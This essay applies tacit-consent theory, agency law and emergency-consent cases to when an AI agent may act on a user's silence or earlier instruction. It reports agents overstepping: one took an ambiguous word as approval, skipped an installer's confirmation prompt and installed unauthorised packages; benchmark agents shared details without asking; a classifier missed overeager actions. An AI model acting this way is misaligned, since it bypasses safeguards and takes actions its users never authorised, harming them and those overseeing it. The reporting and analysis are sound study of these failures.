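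The philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence is genuine consent in a 1976 article, "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation". He revised that account in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), a book on whether citizens have a moral duty to obey their governments. John Locke and others had argued that people tacitly consent to a government just by living in its territory. Simmons wanted to find out what tacit consent would have to be for such an argument to work.

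His example is a company board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, that attendance is mandatory, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. By staying silent, the directors give the chairman a right to move the meeting that he would not otherwise have, and they take on an obligation to come. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count in this way:

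1. The person knows that the situation calls for her consent, which means that she must be awake and aware of what is happening.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for her.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from a misunderstanding. The other two ensure that the silent person could have objected. If directors had to cut off an arm or perform a perfect back handspring to show dissent, their silence wouldn't mean anything. But Simmons doesn't think ordinary nerves cancel consent. A director who keeps quiet because he is shy of the chairman, or because he wants a lift to the station afterwards, has still consented.

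The last point separates consent from agreement. On Simmons's account, a director who privately thinks the new date is foolish is still obliged to turn up. Kakabadse and Kakabadse (2025), in *How silence shapes board decisions*, describe whether to speak up when something feels wrong as a dilemma boards still face, and they see it as a matter of a board's culture more than of individual courage. A chairman who wants to know what his directors think would learn little from their silence. A user has less reason to be shy with an AI agent, so her silence is less likely to hide disagreement for that reason.

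Simmons insists that tacit consent must be intentional. Edward disagrees in *Unintentional Consent*, using a version of the example in which one director is daydreaming when the chairman makes his announcement. The director's silence expresses nothing, but Edward thinks it would be ordinary for a colleague to tell him later that he had consented and now had to come. Edward suggests replacing the intention requirement with a requirement that the person be responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer is responsible because he could have paid attention, so his silence counts as consent.

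Edward's proposal is plausible for a board meeting, where directors have a duty to follow the discussion and the worst result is an inconvenient meeting date. It would not justify the undisclosed timer, because a user who is looking up an answer on another monitor is not neglecting a duty and has not been told about the timer. The proposal is more plausible for a user who sets a timer, knows that questions are coming, and then ignores them.

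*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone actually consented, which evidence can overturn. That would let the daydreamer explain himself afterwards and perhaps be excused from the meeting. It would help a user less if her agent had already sent an email, because explaining wouldn't unsend it.

### Silence procedures at NATO and the United Nations

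International bodies make some serious decisions by agreeing in advance that silence will count as consent. NATO acts by consensus, and its Secretary General can circulate a draft decision with a deadline. If no member objects in time, the decision stands. A single objection, known as "breaking silence", stops the draft. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, France and Belgium broke silence on a proposal to begin planning for the defence of Turkey.

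The UN General Assembly adopted a similar procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic made it hard for delegates to meet. It authorised its president to circulate drafts to all members for at least 72 hours and to treat them as adopted if nobody objected. A resolution calling for global solidarity against Covid-19 passed this way in early April, but objections stopped a rival text from Russia.

These procedures meet Simmons's conditions fairly well. The members have a specific text, they know the deadline, and they can object with a short message. Objecting may strain diplomatic relations, and a government that dislikes a text may let it pass to avoid being the only one to block it, but this pressure is closer to a director's nervousness about objecting than to a threat. Delegations also have staff to read such drafts, so they are much less likely to miss a message than one person working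 alone. Developers who copied the deadline without the staff would lose much of what makes the procedure fair.

### Three designs for an AI agent

The table applies Simmons's conditions to the July 2026 timer, the timer that users can now switch on, and an instruction about one draft.

| Condition | Undisclosed 60-second timeout | Timeout the user switched on | "If I do not answer by six, send the draft" |
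|---|---|---|---|
| She knows her silence will count as consent | No, unless she sees the countdown in the last 20 seconds | Yes in general, but for a particular question only if she sees it | Yes, because she made the rule |
| She has a reasonable time to object and knows how | No | Yes if she is at her desk and the time suits the question | Yes if she gives the instruction well before six |
| She knows when the time ends | Only once the countdown appears | Yes, if she remembers the setting and knows when the question appeared | Yes |
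| Objecting is easy | Yes if she is at the keyboard | Yes if she is at the keyboard | Yes if she can reach the agent |
| Objecting does not cost her much | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The undisclosed timeout fails for almost everyone. The other two designs work while the user is awake and watching. A user who reads a question, is content with the answer on the screen and lets her own timer run out has given tacit consent in the full sense. But people mostly want these arrangements for when they are away. Suppose the user gives her instruction about the draft at noon and falls asleep at three. At six she is not aware of anything, so her silence is not consent under Simmons's conditions. Yet the agent does not seem to wrong her by sending the draft.

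The agent has permission because she consented at noon, when she gave an express instruction with a condition attached. Her silence at six only met the condition. The agent would have had the same permission if she had chosen a different condition, such as "if the office has closed by six, send the draft", even though an office closing is not consent. Simmons himself allows that his conditions can fall away if a person confirms that she means her silence as consent, and in this case the confirmation alone gives the agent permission.

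The same is true of a user who switches on the timer and goes to bed. Any permission the agent has at three in the morning comes from her changing the setting the evening before. A defender of the strict view can therefore accept both arrangements in principle, since each contains an expressed yes. The remaining dispute is about how much each yes can cover.

### How far the earlier yes reaches

The draft and the timer differ most in what the user knows beforehand. A user who has read the draft knows exactly what will happen at six, while a user who switches on a timer has agreed to a procedure and will learn what it covers only when the questions arrive.

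Edward argues that agreeing to a procedure can be enough to make later silence count as consent. Suppose people who join a board expressly agree that anyone who stays silent after a clear proposal will count as consenting to it, whatever they intend. If consent can change a person's rights, Edward asks, why can't it change them in this way? He distinguishes this from a contract with small print, which at least specifies what the signatory is agreeing to.

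Consent can probably do this, but only within limits that depend on the setting. The daydreaming director may have to attend a meeting on Tuesday, but he has not agreed to sell his house to the chairman, even if the chairman proposed it clearly and waited for objections, because a board's rules are for board business. The law's exceptions have similar limits. Hobbs could rely on his customer's silence for eelskins of the usual kind and length, but his case would have been much weaker if he had sent saddles. A German merchant's letter binds the recipient only if it stays reasonably close to what the two discussed.

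On the same principle, a timer covers the kinds of question that the user had reason to expect when she set it. If she switched it on after a week of questions about file names and page layouts, it covers more of those but does not clearly cover the first question about deleting backups. The current setting can't distinguish between them, because one time limit applies to every question. Tsukuboshi sensibly recommends a longer limit, or none, for tasks likely to involve important decisions, but the user has to predict which tasks those are. A setting that let her choose "continue" for layout and "wait" for deletions and payments would record more informed consent.

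She also needs to know what her silence will count as. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), the timer submits no selection if she has chosen nothing, even when the dialog marks one option as recommended. A user might well assume that the timer will choose the recommended option. She would then have agreed to let the work continue, but she would be mistaken about what the agent would receive.

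The user also has to make the arrangement herself, which is a good reason to keep the timeout in personal settings. Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code works when it runs inside another program. Claude Code now denies a permission answer from that program if the answer sets an undocumented away-from-keyboard timeout. The changelog entry doesn't include a reason, but the change removes one way for other software to set a time limit on a question without the user's knowledge.

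Circumstances can change between the user's yes and the deadline. Suppose the draft is a price quotation, and at four o'clock the agent reads an email in which the supplier doubles its prices, which the user's instruction did not cover. The agent should hold the quotation and tell her why, unless it knows that a late quotation would be worse for her than a wrong one. The Tennessee court did hold a silent wholesaler to an order after a large rise in prices, but the wholesaler had had two months to answer and could have profited from its silence at the shopkeeper's expense. A user who is in a meeting all afternoon is not speculating against anyone. If she had read the supplier's email herself and deliberately let six o'clock pass, she would have much less reason to complain if the agent sent the quotation.

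She must also be able to change her mind until the agent acts. If she writes "don't send it" at two minutes to six and the agent checks its messages once an hour, she has answered in time but the agent will not see her reply. Immediately before sending the draft, an agent that relies on a rule like hers therefore has to check every channel she might use. It should also treat an unclear reply, such as "Wait, is that the right figure?", as an answer, which means the condition for sending the draft no longer holds.

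A standing timer is harder to withdraw than a single instruction, because people forget about it. A user may switch it on for one long job in July, leave it on, and by December have forgotten that the agent takes her silence as consent. She can still switch it off, but nothing prompts her to. An expiry date or a reminder at the start of each session would help. If she goes into hospital without warning, the instruction about the draft expires by six that evening, but under the timer the agent will keep taking her silence as consent for as long as it has work to do.

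## The view that the original instruction already covers the act

People who hold the third position think that a user who sets an agent a task also permits the ordinary steps the task requires. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to send out her newsletter, and the main photograph is too large for the mailing service. The agent asks whether it may shrink the photograph and hears nothing. On this view, it may do so because she allowed that when she set the task, so its permission does not depend on her silence.

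The case for this view is mainly practical. Nobody can list every step of a job in advance, and a user who had to approve each one might as well do the job herself. A law textbook from Lumen Learning similarly argues that people could not use human agents efficiently if the agents could do only what they were explicitly told. If an employer tells her assistant to deposit a cheque today, he may drive to the bank unless she has forbidden it.

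Agency law has long dealt with this question. It calls the person who gives the task the principal, and the person or company that acts for her the legal agent. Lawyers developed this law for people and companies, so it doesn't settle what an AI agent may do, but it shows where the limits of an instruction usually lie.

### What an instruction includes

The third Restatement of Agency is the standard American summary of agency law, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of the relevant sections. Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to act that way. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) reprints, extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers call the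 authority she spelled out express authority and the rest implied authority. If she hires someone to drive a package across the country, he has express authority to deliver it and implied authority to buy petrol at her expense.

Two more of Open Casebook's examples show how the test limits a legal agent. In one, a shop owner gives her assistant five dollars to fetch her a coffee, and he buys a $12,000 espresso machine on her account so that she will always have some. He probably had no authority, because nobody could reasonably take her request that way. In the other, the assistant reads in a trade magazine that shop owners usually like their assistants to bring them coffee, so he buys her a cup and has the seller bill her. He probably had no authority for that either, because his belief about what shop owners like, even if correct, came from the magazine and not from her.

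The magazine example is the more useful warning for AI agents. A language model has learned from text what people usually want, which helps it interpret an instruction. If the user has given no relevant instruction, that knowledge only shows what other people would probably say.

A short instruction can authorize a lot, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dweck v. Nasser* shows. Alberto Nasser, who controlled Kids International, was in a long lawsuit with the company's former president, Gila Dweck. He told Amnon Shiboleth, his friend and main lawyer for over 20 years, to "speak in his name" in the settlement talks, and later "to get it done". Shiboleth agreed to a settlement on 19 November 2007. Nasser then refused to sign it, saying he had never meant to give up his right to approve the final text, but the court held him to the settlement.

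Shiboleth was not Nasser's official lawyer in the case, so the court had to rely on agency law. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Addresses Authority to Bind Party in Settlement Agreement* (2008) quotes the court as saying that agency depends on the facts of each case. Here, the evidence of Shiboleth's authority was strong. Nasser had read earlier drafts and consented to the main terms, and Shiboleth reminded him afterwards that he had agreed on seven separate occasions. The months beforehand gave "Get it done" much of its meaning. A user who types the same words to an AI agent at the start of a new session gives it much less context.

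The Nebraska Supreme Court set the limit in a 2009 case that Open Casebook also reprints. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother, Manda Baker, for years. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, she left the admission papers to him, and he signed a stack of forms without reading them. One form was an agreement to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. After she died, he sued the home for negligence, and the home relied on his signature.

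The court held that Frank had authority to sign the papers the home required but not the arbitration agreement, because that form was optional and gave up his mother's right to a jury trial. In a similar 2014 Pennsylvania case, a federal court upheld a wife's signature on such an agreement. Her husband, who was blind, had told a nurse that his wife should sign for him, and he stayed in the room while she read and signed everything.

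AI agents often encounter forms like Frank's. If a user asks an agent to open an account with an airline, it can accept the terms that the airline requires, but an optional box for sharing her travel history with advertisers is not part of opening the account, even if the airline puts it on the same page.

### Apparent authority and ratification

Two other rules can bind a principal to an act she never permitted, and it would be easy to mistake them for permission.

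Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, a legal agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent acts for the principal and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose a bakery owner introduces her assistant to a flour supplier as her buyer, and later tells him privately not to spend more than £500. If he then orders £900 of flour, the supplier can hold her to the order. The assistant has still broken her instruction, and section 8.09 requires him to act only within his actual authority. Similarly, a shop may be able to hold a user to a purchase that an AI agent made through her account, but this protects the shop and is not evidence that the agent had permission to buy things.

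Ratification, the subject of section 4.01, is approval after the event. If the bakery owner hears about the £900 order and tells the supplier to deliver, the order binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, writes in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and that the approval must make clear which act it covers. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, likewise requires a "conscious and affirmative decision".

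DeMott illustrates the second condition with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without his permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client got his $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurance company then argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the money. The court would not accept this without examining the facts further, since nothing the client had signed suggested that taking a payment from the fund would ratify the settlement.

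Silence is rarely enough for ratification either. In DeMott's view, a principal who learns what her legal agent has done and says nothing has not shown that she consents. A court may infer consent if she also keeps the benefit of the act, or if her past dealings with the third party would lead him to take her silence as approval. South African law is stricter, and treats her conduct as ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

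An agent can't use ratification to decide what to do, because nobody can ratify an act before it happens. An AI agent that goes ahead because the user will probably approve when she gets back has only a prediction that she will give permission. Her later approval may not mean that she is content. DeMott points out that a principal sometimes ratifies an act only because undoing it would be worse for her. The bakery owner may accept the £900 of flour to avoid a quarrel with her only supplier.

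### When a failure to object widens authority

A principal's silence does give a legal agent more authority when she has let similar acts pass before. Quimbee's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* describes a Kentucky church that regularly hired Bill Hogan to paint its building and let him take on his brother Sam as a helper. In 1986 a church elder hired Bill again, and neither of them mentioned a helper. Bill brought in Sam, who got hurt and claimed workers' compensation from the church. The court found that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam. Casebriefs' *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* explains that what a legal agent has done for the principal before is strong evidence of what she means him to do now.

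Under the general rule in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), a principal who acquiesces in a series of acts by a legal agent indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. One side argued that an insurance agent could issue a type of provisional cover because he had done so for ten years with the knowledge of the insurer's general agent. The Iowa court in *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Com. State Bank* cited the rule when it held that a manager had implied authority to endorse cheques, but his written contract also gave him complete charge of the property.

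Here too, permission must come from the principal. The court in *Schlick v. Berg* wrote that "All authority must be traced to the principal", but she can express it by her conduct as well as in words. Her silence counts only where she would be expected to speak, as in contract law, and a Texas court quotes a Restatement comment to that effect in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*.

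She must also have known about the earlier acts. The High Court of Australia (1906) required proof of this before a legal agent's past conduct could count against the people he worked for. The same idea protects principals against claims that they ratified an agent's act. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case in which a marketing company broke the law on automated calls and messages, but its client was not liable. The client did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

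The new act must also be of the same kind as the old ones. Frank Koricic's mother had let him sign medical forms for years, and the trial judge thought this permission covered the arbitration agreement, but the higher court disagreed.

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps in an hour and record them all in a log that nobody opens. If it has emptied a user's downloads folder every Friday since March and she has never noticed, she has not accepted the practice. If it sent her a short note each time and she read the notes, it has a fair basis for emptying the folder again this Friday without asking, but not for deleting her tax returns. Nor should it work up to the tax returns by deleting old invoices and then bank statements, each only a little more sensitive than the last. It should compare each new act with what she knew about and accepted, because she may have missed the last few steps.

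### What an unanswered question adds

An agent that has asked a question and heard nothing is in one of two situations. If the original instruction covers the act, the agent already has permission and the user's silence adds nothing to it. If the instruction does not cover the act, the agent needed a new yes and hasn't received one. Anyone who defends the agent by pointing to the instruction therefore has to show that it would have covered the act even if the agent had never asked. (An emergency may let a legal agent go beyond his instructions, but the reason for that is the emergency.)

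An agent's decision to ask can be evidence that the original instruction did not cover the act. Actual authority depends on what a legal agent reasonably believes when he acts. Suppose an assistant writes to the bakery owner, "Am I allowed to sell the old delivery van?", gets no answer and sells it. He will find it hard to argue later that he thought he had permission all along.

But agents also ask for other reasons. A decorator whose client has told him to paint the hall however he likes may still ask which of two whites she prefers. He asks out of courtesy, and she might be annoyed to come home to a bare wall because she missed his message. If every question cancelled an agent's existing permission, sensible developers would build agents that asked less, and users would lose the chance to express preferences about small things. Thariq's remark that he had not meant Claude Code's question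 tool as a safety gate fits this reply.

The reply is correct that a question alone doesn't show that the agent lacked authority. But even a courteous question changes what the other person expects. When the client reads "Shall I use the warmer white?", she will normally assume that the decorator is waiting for her answer, and she may take the afternoon to think about it. If he starts painting ten minutes later, he has misled her, even though he could have painted the hall without asking.

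An AI agent can avoid this by deciding, before it asks, whether it could go ahead without an answer, and saying so in the question. For example, it might write, "I can pick the font myself if you're busy, but I won't delete the old mailing list until you reply." Deciding first matters because after ten minutes of silence, with the rest of the job waiting, almost any question about permission can look as if it had only been about a preference.

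Permission from an earlier instruction can also expire, as in the example of the price quotation. Under the general rule in section 3.09 of the Restatement, a legal agent loses his authority when circumstances change so much that he should conclude the principal would no longer agree.

The rule about illness is more generous to legal agents. Under section 3.08, a principal who loses the capacity to make decisions can no longer authorise anything, but her legal agent's authority ends only when he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared her incapable. On that approach, an AI agent whose user is unexpectedly in hospital could keep sending the weekly newsletter she had asked for, but it would have no more permission than before to answer new questions on her behalf.

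### How auto mode reads an instruction

Anthropic applies a version of this view in auto mode, a setting that lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program reads files and edits those inside the project without any check, since the user can review and reverse the edits. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks most other actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous and that the user has not authorised.

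Under the classifier's instructions, the user has authorised only what she asked for, and anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until she says otherwise. Asking the agent to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise it to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. Anthropic's current documentation adds that a general request never counts as explicit permission for a risky act. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

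Auto mode is therefore close to agency law for routine steps and to the strict position for destructive ones. This division is sensible because routine steps are easy to undo.

What auto mode blocks by default has already changed. According to the engineering article, it blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, but according to the current documentation, it allows this in the repository where the user is working. A user who relied on the earlier rule would have to notice the change and add a rule that makes the program ask her first.

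Anthropic also tested how well the classifier recognises the limits of an instruction. It collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far while trying to help, and in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The full system let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. In one type of case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In another, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern", which is close to the Arkansas court's requirement of a series of acts.

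These figures come from the developer's own test on a small sample from its own staff, so the rate could be quite different for other users. The kind of mistake is more informative than the rate. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

A stricter reading blocks more harmless work, which is part of the difficulty. The classifier runs in two stages, a quick check that tends to block and a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary use. With both stages, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones.

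Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier out of concern that an agent might persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Implied authority generally has this weakness as a safeguard, because someone can connect almost any step to the task's goal after the fact, and a language model is good at writing such justifications.

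Delegation creates another gap. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a second agent, that agent receives its orders where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent made up looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the order at the handover. Similarly, under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent may appoint another to help him only if he has authority to do so.

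AI companies' published rules for their models give similar but more general guidance. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do as one of the standards of a good professional. The September 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to act autonomously only within a scope shared with the user, which covers the goals they may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and when they must stop and ask. A model following either document still has to judge whether an instruction to "clean up the pull request" includes a force-push.

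### Agents that find permission where there is none

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that acted on a single ambiguous word. The agent handled daily operations for a university research group. It recommended installing a new software tool, but a second agent that reviewed its work objected, and the head of the lab agreed to hold off. The second agent told the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the message.

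Six hours after the agent recommended the tool, the head of the lab forwarded it a social media thread about the tool for discussion. When he asked whether the agent had any insights from the day, it presented the tool as the solution to a problem with the lab's systems. He answered "continué", which he habitually used to mean "keep talking". The agent replied, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and began installing it in the same turn.

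The installer stopped to ask for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the question. The agent added 107 components, overwrote the list of skills it was supposed to use, and then tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system refused. The head of the lab noticed twelve minutes after the exchange began and told the agent to stop. The reviewing agent found and removed one unauthorised package the next day, but only a closer inspection days later revealed the rest of the damage.

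On its own, the word might have counted as a yes. But Section 2.02 of the Restatement requires a legal agent to interpret the principal's words in light of everything the agent has notice of, and the AI had notice of a refusal from the same day. The AI's reply also requested approval in form only, since the head of the lab had no time to answer before the installation started, so even silence would have been impossible to interpret.

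Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, and he and Maiga are cautious about drawing conclusions from one case. The agent had free use of the computer, and its instructions conflicted. It was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning a refusal into a rule that the software enforces, so that an agent can't weigh it against other messages.

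Controlled tests suggest that agents often fail to ask permission even when clearly told to. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on simulated tasks such as booking a flight or applying for an apartment. The simulated user told each agent to share only what the service needed and named two personal details that it must not share without asking her. In tasks with no added pressure, the agents sent one of those details without asking in 22% of runs. The service needed such a detail in 43% of the situations, so the agents failed to ask in roughly half the cases where they should have.

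In 97.9% of these violations, the service needed the detail that the agent disclosed. The agents behaved as though the task itself gave them permission to share it, which would have been a fair reading if the user had said nothing about it. But an express limit overrides implied authority, just as the assistant with the cheque may not drive to the bank if his employer has told him to walk. When the user's notes said that she was undecided about a preference and wanted to be asked, the agents asked in only 46% of runs.

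Liu also tested how agents understand an instruction to cancel a subscription when the company's website offers a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. When the user had not, agents accepted an offer in 168 of 1,343 attempts, all involving the same four models. It is hard to see how "Please cancel" could cover accepting a discount, though it surely covers clicking past one.

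Respecting these limits did not require constant questions. The models that did best overall tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, and a simple program with fixed rules completed every task correctly without asking any. The simulated users always answered and stated their rules explicitly, so the results don't show how agents behave when nobody replies or when they have to infer the rules. Liu also did not test the leading commercial models. Still, an agent that overlooks a written instruction to ask is unlikely to reliably respect limits that the user never stated.

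### Permission that belongs to someone else

Even a clear instruction covers only what the principal has the right to permit. In one incident from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would now block this, partly because the job might have belonged to someone else. If it did, the user could not have authorised the deletion by naming the job, approving the deletion if the agent had asked, or saying nothing.

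Ownership is not always obvious, especially at work. A manager may be entitled to cancel any job her team runs, because the company owns them all and has put her in charge, while a colleague may be entitled to cancel only his own. The agent has to find out which of them it is working for. A person also can't delegate some acts to anyone. Under Section 3.04 of the Restatement, if the law requires someone to do a thing personally, it does not count if a legal agent does it instead.

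In cases like these the agent has asked the wrong person. Waiting longer for the user won't help, because her approval would not be enough. The agent should ask the owner of the job, and if he doesn't answer either, it should leave the job running.

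## The view that consent may be presumed in an emergency

The fourth position is that an agent may act without permission when nobody can reach the person whose decision it is and waiting would seriously harm her. Judges developed this idea for surgeons, ships' captains and strangers who help at accidents, and the simplest cases are uncontroversial. If a man steps in front of a lorry, a passer-by may drag him back without asking.

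The best argument for this position appeals to the value that the strict view protects, a person's control over her own affairs. An agent that waits usually preserves that control, because she can still say yes or no later. But if she is unconscious and bleeding to death, waiting means she will die before she can decide. A doctor who treats her makes one decision in her place and preserves her ability to make later ones.

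### When a patient cannot answer

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989). F was a 36-year-old woman with the general mental capacity of a child of four or five, and pregnancy would have been disastrous for her. The judges held that doctors could lawfully sterilise her although she was unable to consent. Lord Goff found no English authority on treating people whose disability prevents them from consenting, so he looked for a principle in older cases about people who had helped others without asking.

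Under his principle, there must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person, and the act must be what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests. Nobody may step in when someone more suitable is available and willing, or against wishes the person has made known. A surgeon whose patient will soon wake up should do only what the patient reasonably needs before she can speak for herself.

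F was in no immediate danger, and Lord Goff thought the test was necessity, which arises most often, but not only, in emergencies. For patients who can normally make their own decisions, though, necessity and emergency nearly always go together, because without urgency a doctor could wait and ask. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) quotes the usual conditions from an American textbook. The patient must be unable to decide, and nobody with authority to decide for her can be available. Delay must threaten her with serious injury or death. It must also be true that a reasonable person would consent and that this patient probably would too. A general statement of American law in *Chambers v. Nottebaum* similarly requires that getting consent first be impracticable.

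Lawyers sometimes say that the unconscious patient has given implied consent. Mr Justice Robins, who wrote the Ontario judgment, thought it more accurate to say that necessity excuses the doctor from needing consent. "Presumed consent" is therefore a loose name for this position. The patient's need gives the doctor a reason to treat her. A guess about what she would say still matters, but mostly as a limit, because what the doctor knows of her wishes can take away his permission to treat her.

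### Four Canadian patients

According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, the surgeon in *Marshall v Curry*, a 1933 Nova Scotia case, was operating on a man's hernia when he found that the patient's left testicle was severely damaged and that he had to remove it to treat the hernia. The patient sued and lost, because neither man had expected the condition and the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's health and possibly his life. The chief justice thought it better to "put consent altogether out of the case" than to pretend the patient had agreed.

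In *Murray v McMurchy*, a 1949 case from British Columbia, a surgeon performing a caesarean section found fibroid tumours in the patient's womb and sterilised her to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy* reports that the court awarded her $3,000 because the fibroids posed no immediate danger, and that her husband's signature on a general consent form made no difference. Both surgeons had an unconscious patient and a sensible medical reason for going further. But this patient could have decided for herself after she woke, and the surgeon saved her at most a second operation.

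A third case involves silence directly. Hop Sang hurt his hand in a car accident in Alberta and told the surgeon that he didn't want it cut off. *Mulloy v. Hop San* recounts that the surgeon replied, in the operating room, that he would be guided by what he found once the patient was under anaesthetic, and Hop Sang said nothing. The surgeon then decided that only amputation would prevent blood poisoning, two other doctors agreed, and he amputated the hand. Past Paper Hero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* explains that the surgeon later sued for his fee, lost, and had to pay modest damages for battery (touching someone unlawfully), although the operation was necessary and he had performed it well. Hop Sang's silence did not withdraw his earlier refusal.

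Georgette Malette was bleeding heavily and could not speak when she reached a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, in June 1979, after a crash that had killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood "under any circumstances". Dr David Shulman read the card but gave her blood when her condition got worse. She recovered, sued him and won $20,000.

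The appeal court upheld the award, although the trial judge had found that Shulman acted competently and may well have saved the patient's life. Under the emergency rule, a doctor may assume that a patient would want help if she could be asked, but not if he knows that she has refused it. Shulman had wondered whether she still held her beliefs, or whether relatives had pressed her to sign the refusal. The court found that he had no evidence for either suspicion. With such evidence, he could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

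Siebrasse (1989), in *Malette v. Shulman*, criticised the trial court's decision as absurd because it treated Malette as $20,000 worse off than if she were dead. He also doubted that a doctor with a dying patient could be expected to assess a card as calmly as a judge does years later. He pointed to at least 16 American cases in which patients had refused blood while conscious. In 11, the judges who had to decide ordered the transfusion.

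Siebrasse is persuasive about how people behave in a crisis, and his figures make it easy to forgive Shulman. They are also a reason to settle the rule in advance, since people deciding at the bedside will often override a refusal they would respect in theory. An AI agent has a weaker excuse than Shulman for overriding a refusal, because the harm it is trying to prevent is usually a loss of money or data, and it can reread the user's instructions in a second.

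### Research on people who cannot consent

Emergency research is harder to justify than emergency treatment, because a trial tests something that may not work. But without such trials, doctors would keep using unproven treatments on people who arrive unconscious. Since 1996, a US Food and Drug Administration regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some of these trials to enrol patients without consent.

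The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. It must also be impossible to get consent in time from them or from someone authorised to decide for them, and impractical to run the study any other way. An ethics board must approve the study, with the agreement of a doctor not involved in it.

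Other safeguards partly substitute for the missing consent. Researchers must consult the communities where the trial will take place and publicise its plans and risks beforehand. An independent committee monitors the data. Within the time the treatment allows, researchers must try to reach each patient's legal representative or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must tell the patient as soon as possible that she is in a trial and may leave it. They must also publish the results.

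The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories, tested these limits between 2003 and 2006. Ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or salt water, the standard treatment because ambulances did not carry blood. But in hospital, the PolyHeme group could keep receiving the substitute for up to 12 hours, while the other group received donated blood.

In 2006 the ethicists Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson wrote an open letter to the boards that had approved the trial. They accepted the ambulance stage but argued that the hospital stage broke the rule, since blood is a satisfactory treatment and hospitals have it. The need that justified enrolling a patient in the ambulance ended when the patient reached the hospital. Among the trial's 714 patients, 13.4% of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others.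 That difference could have been due to chance, and the ethicists' objection didn't depend on it.

People who did not want to take part could ask for a blue bracelet that said so. The bracelet worked like Malette's card, but not wearing one was little evidence of consent, because most people had never heard of the study. The regulation doesn't treat the lack of a bracelet as consent, and its title describes it as an exception from informed consent.

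### Horses, tomatoes and wheat

The law has a similar rule for property, known as agency of necessity. An Australian law textbook from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions. The owner must have entrusted the property to the person who acts, and the act must be commercially necessary. Contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and the person must act honestly in the owner's interest.

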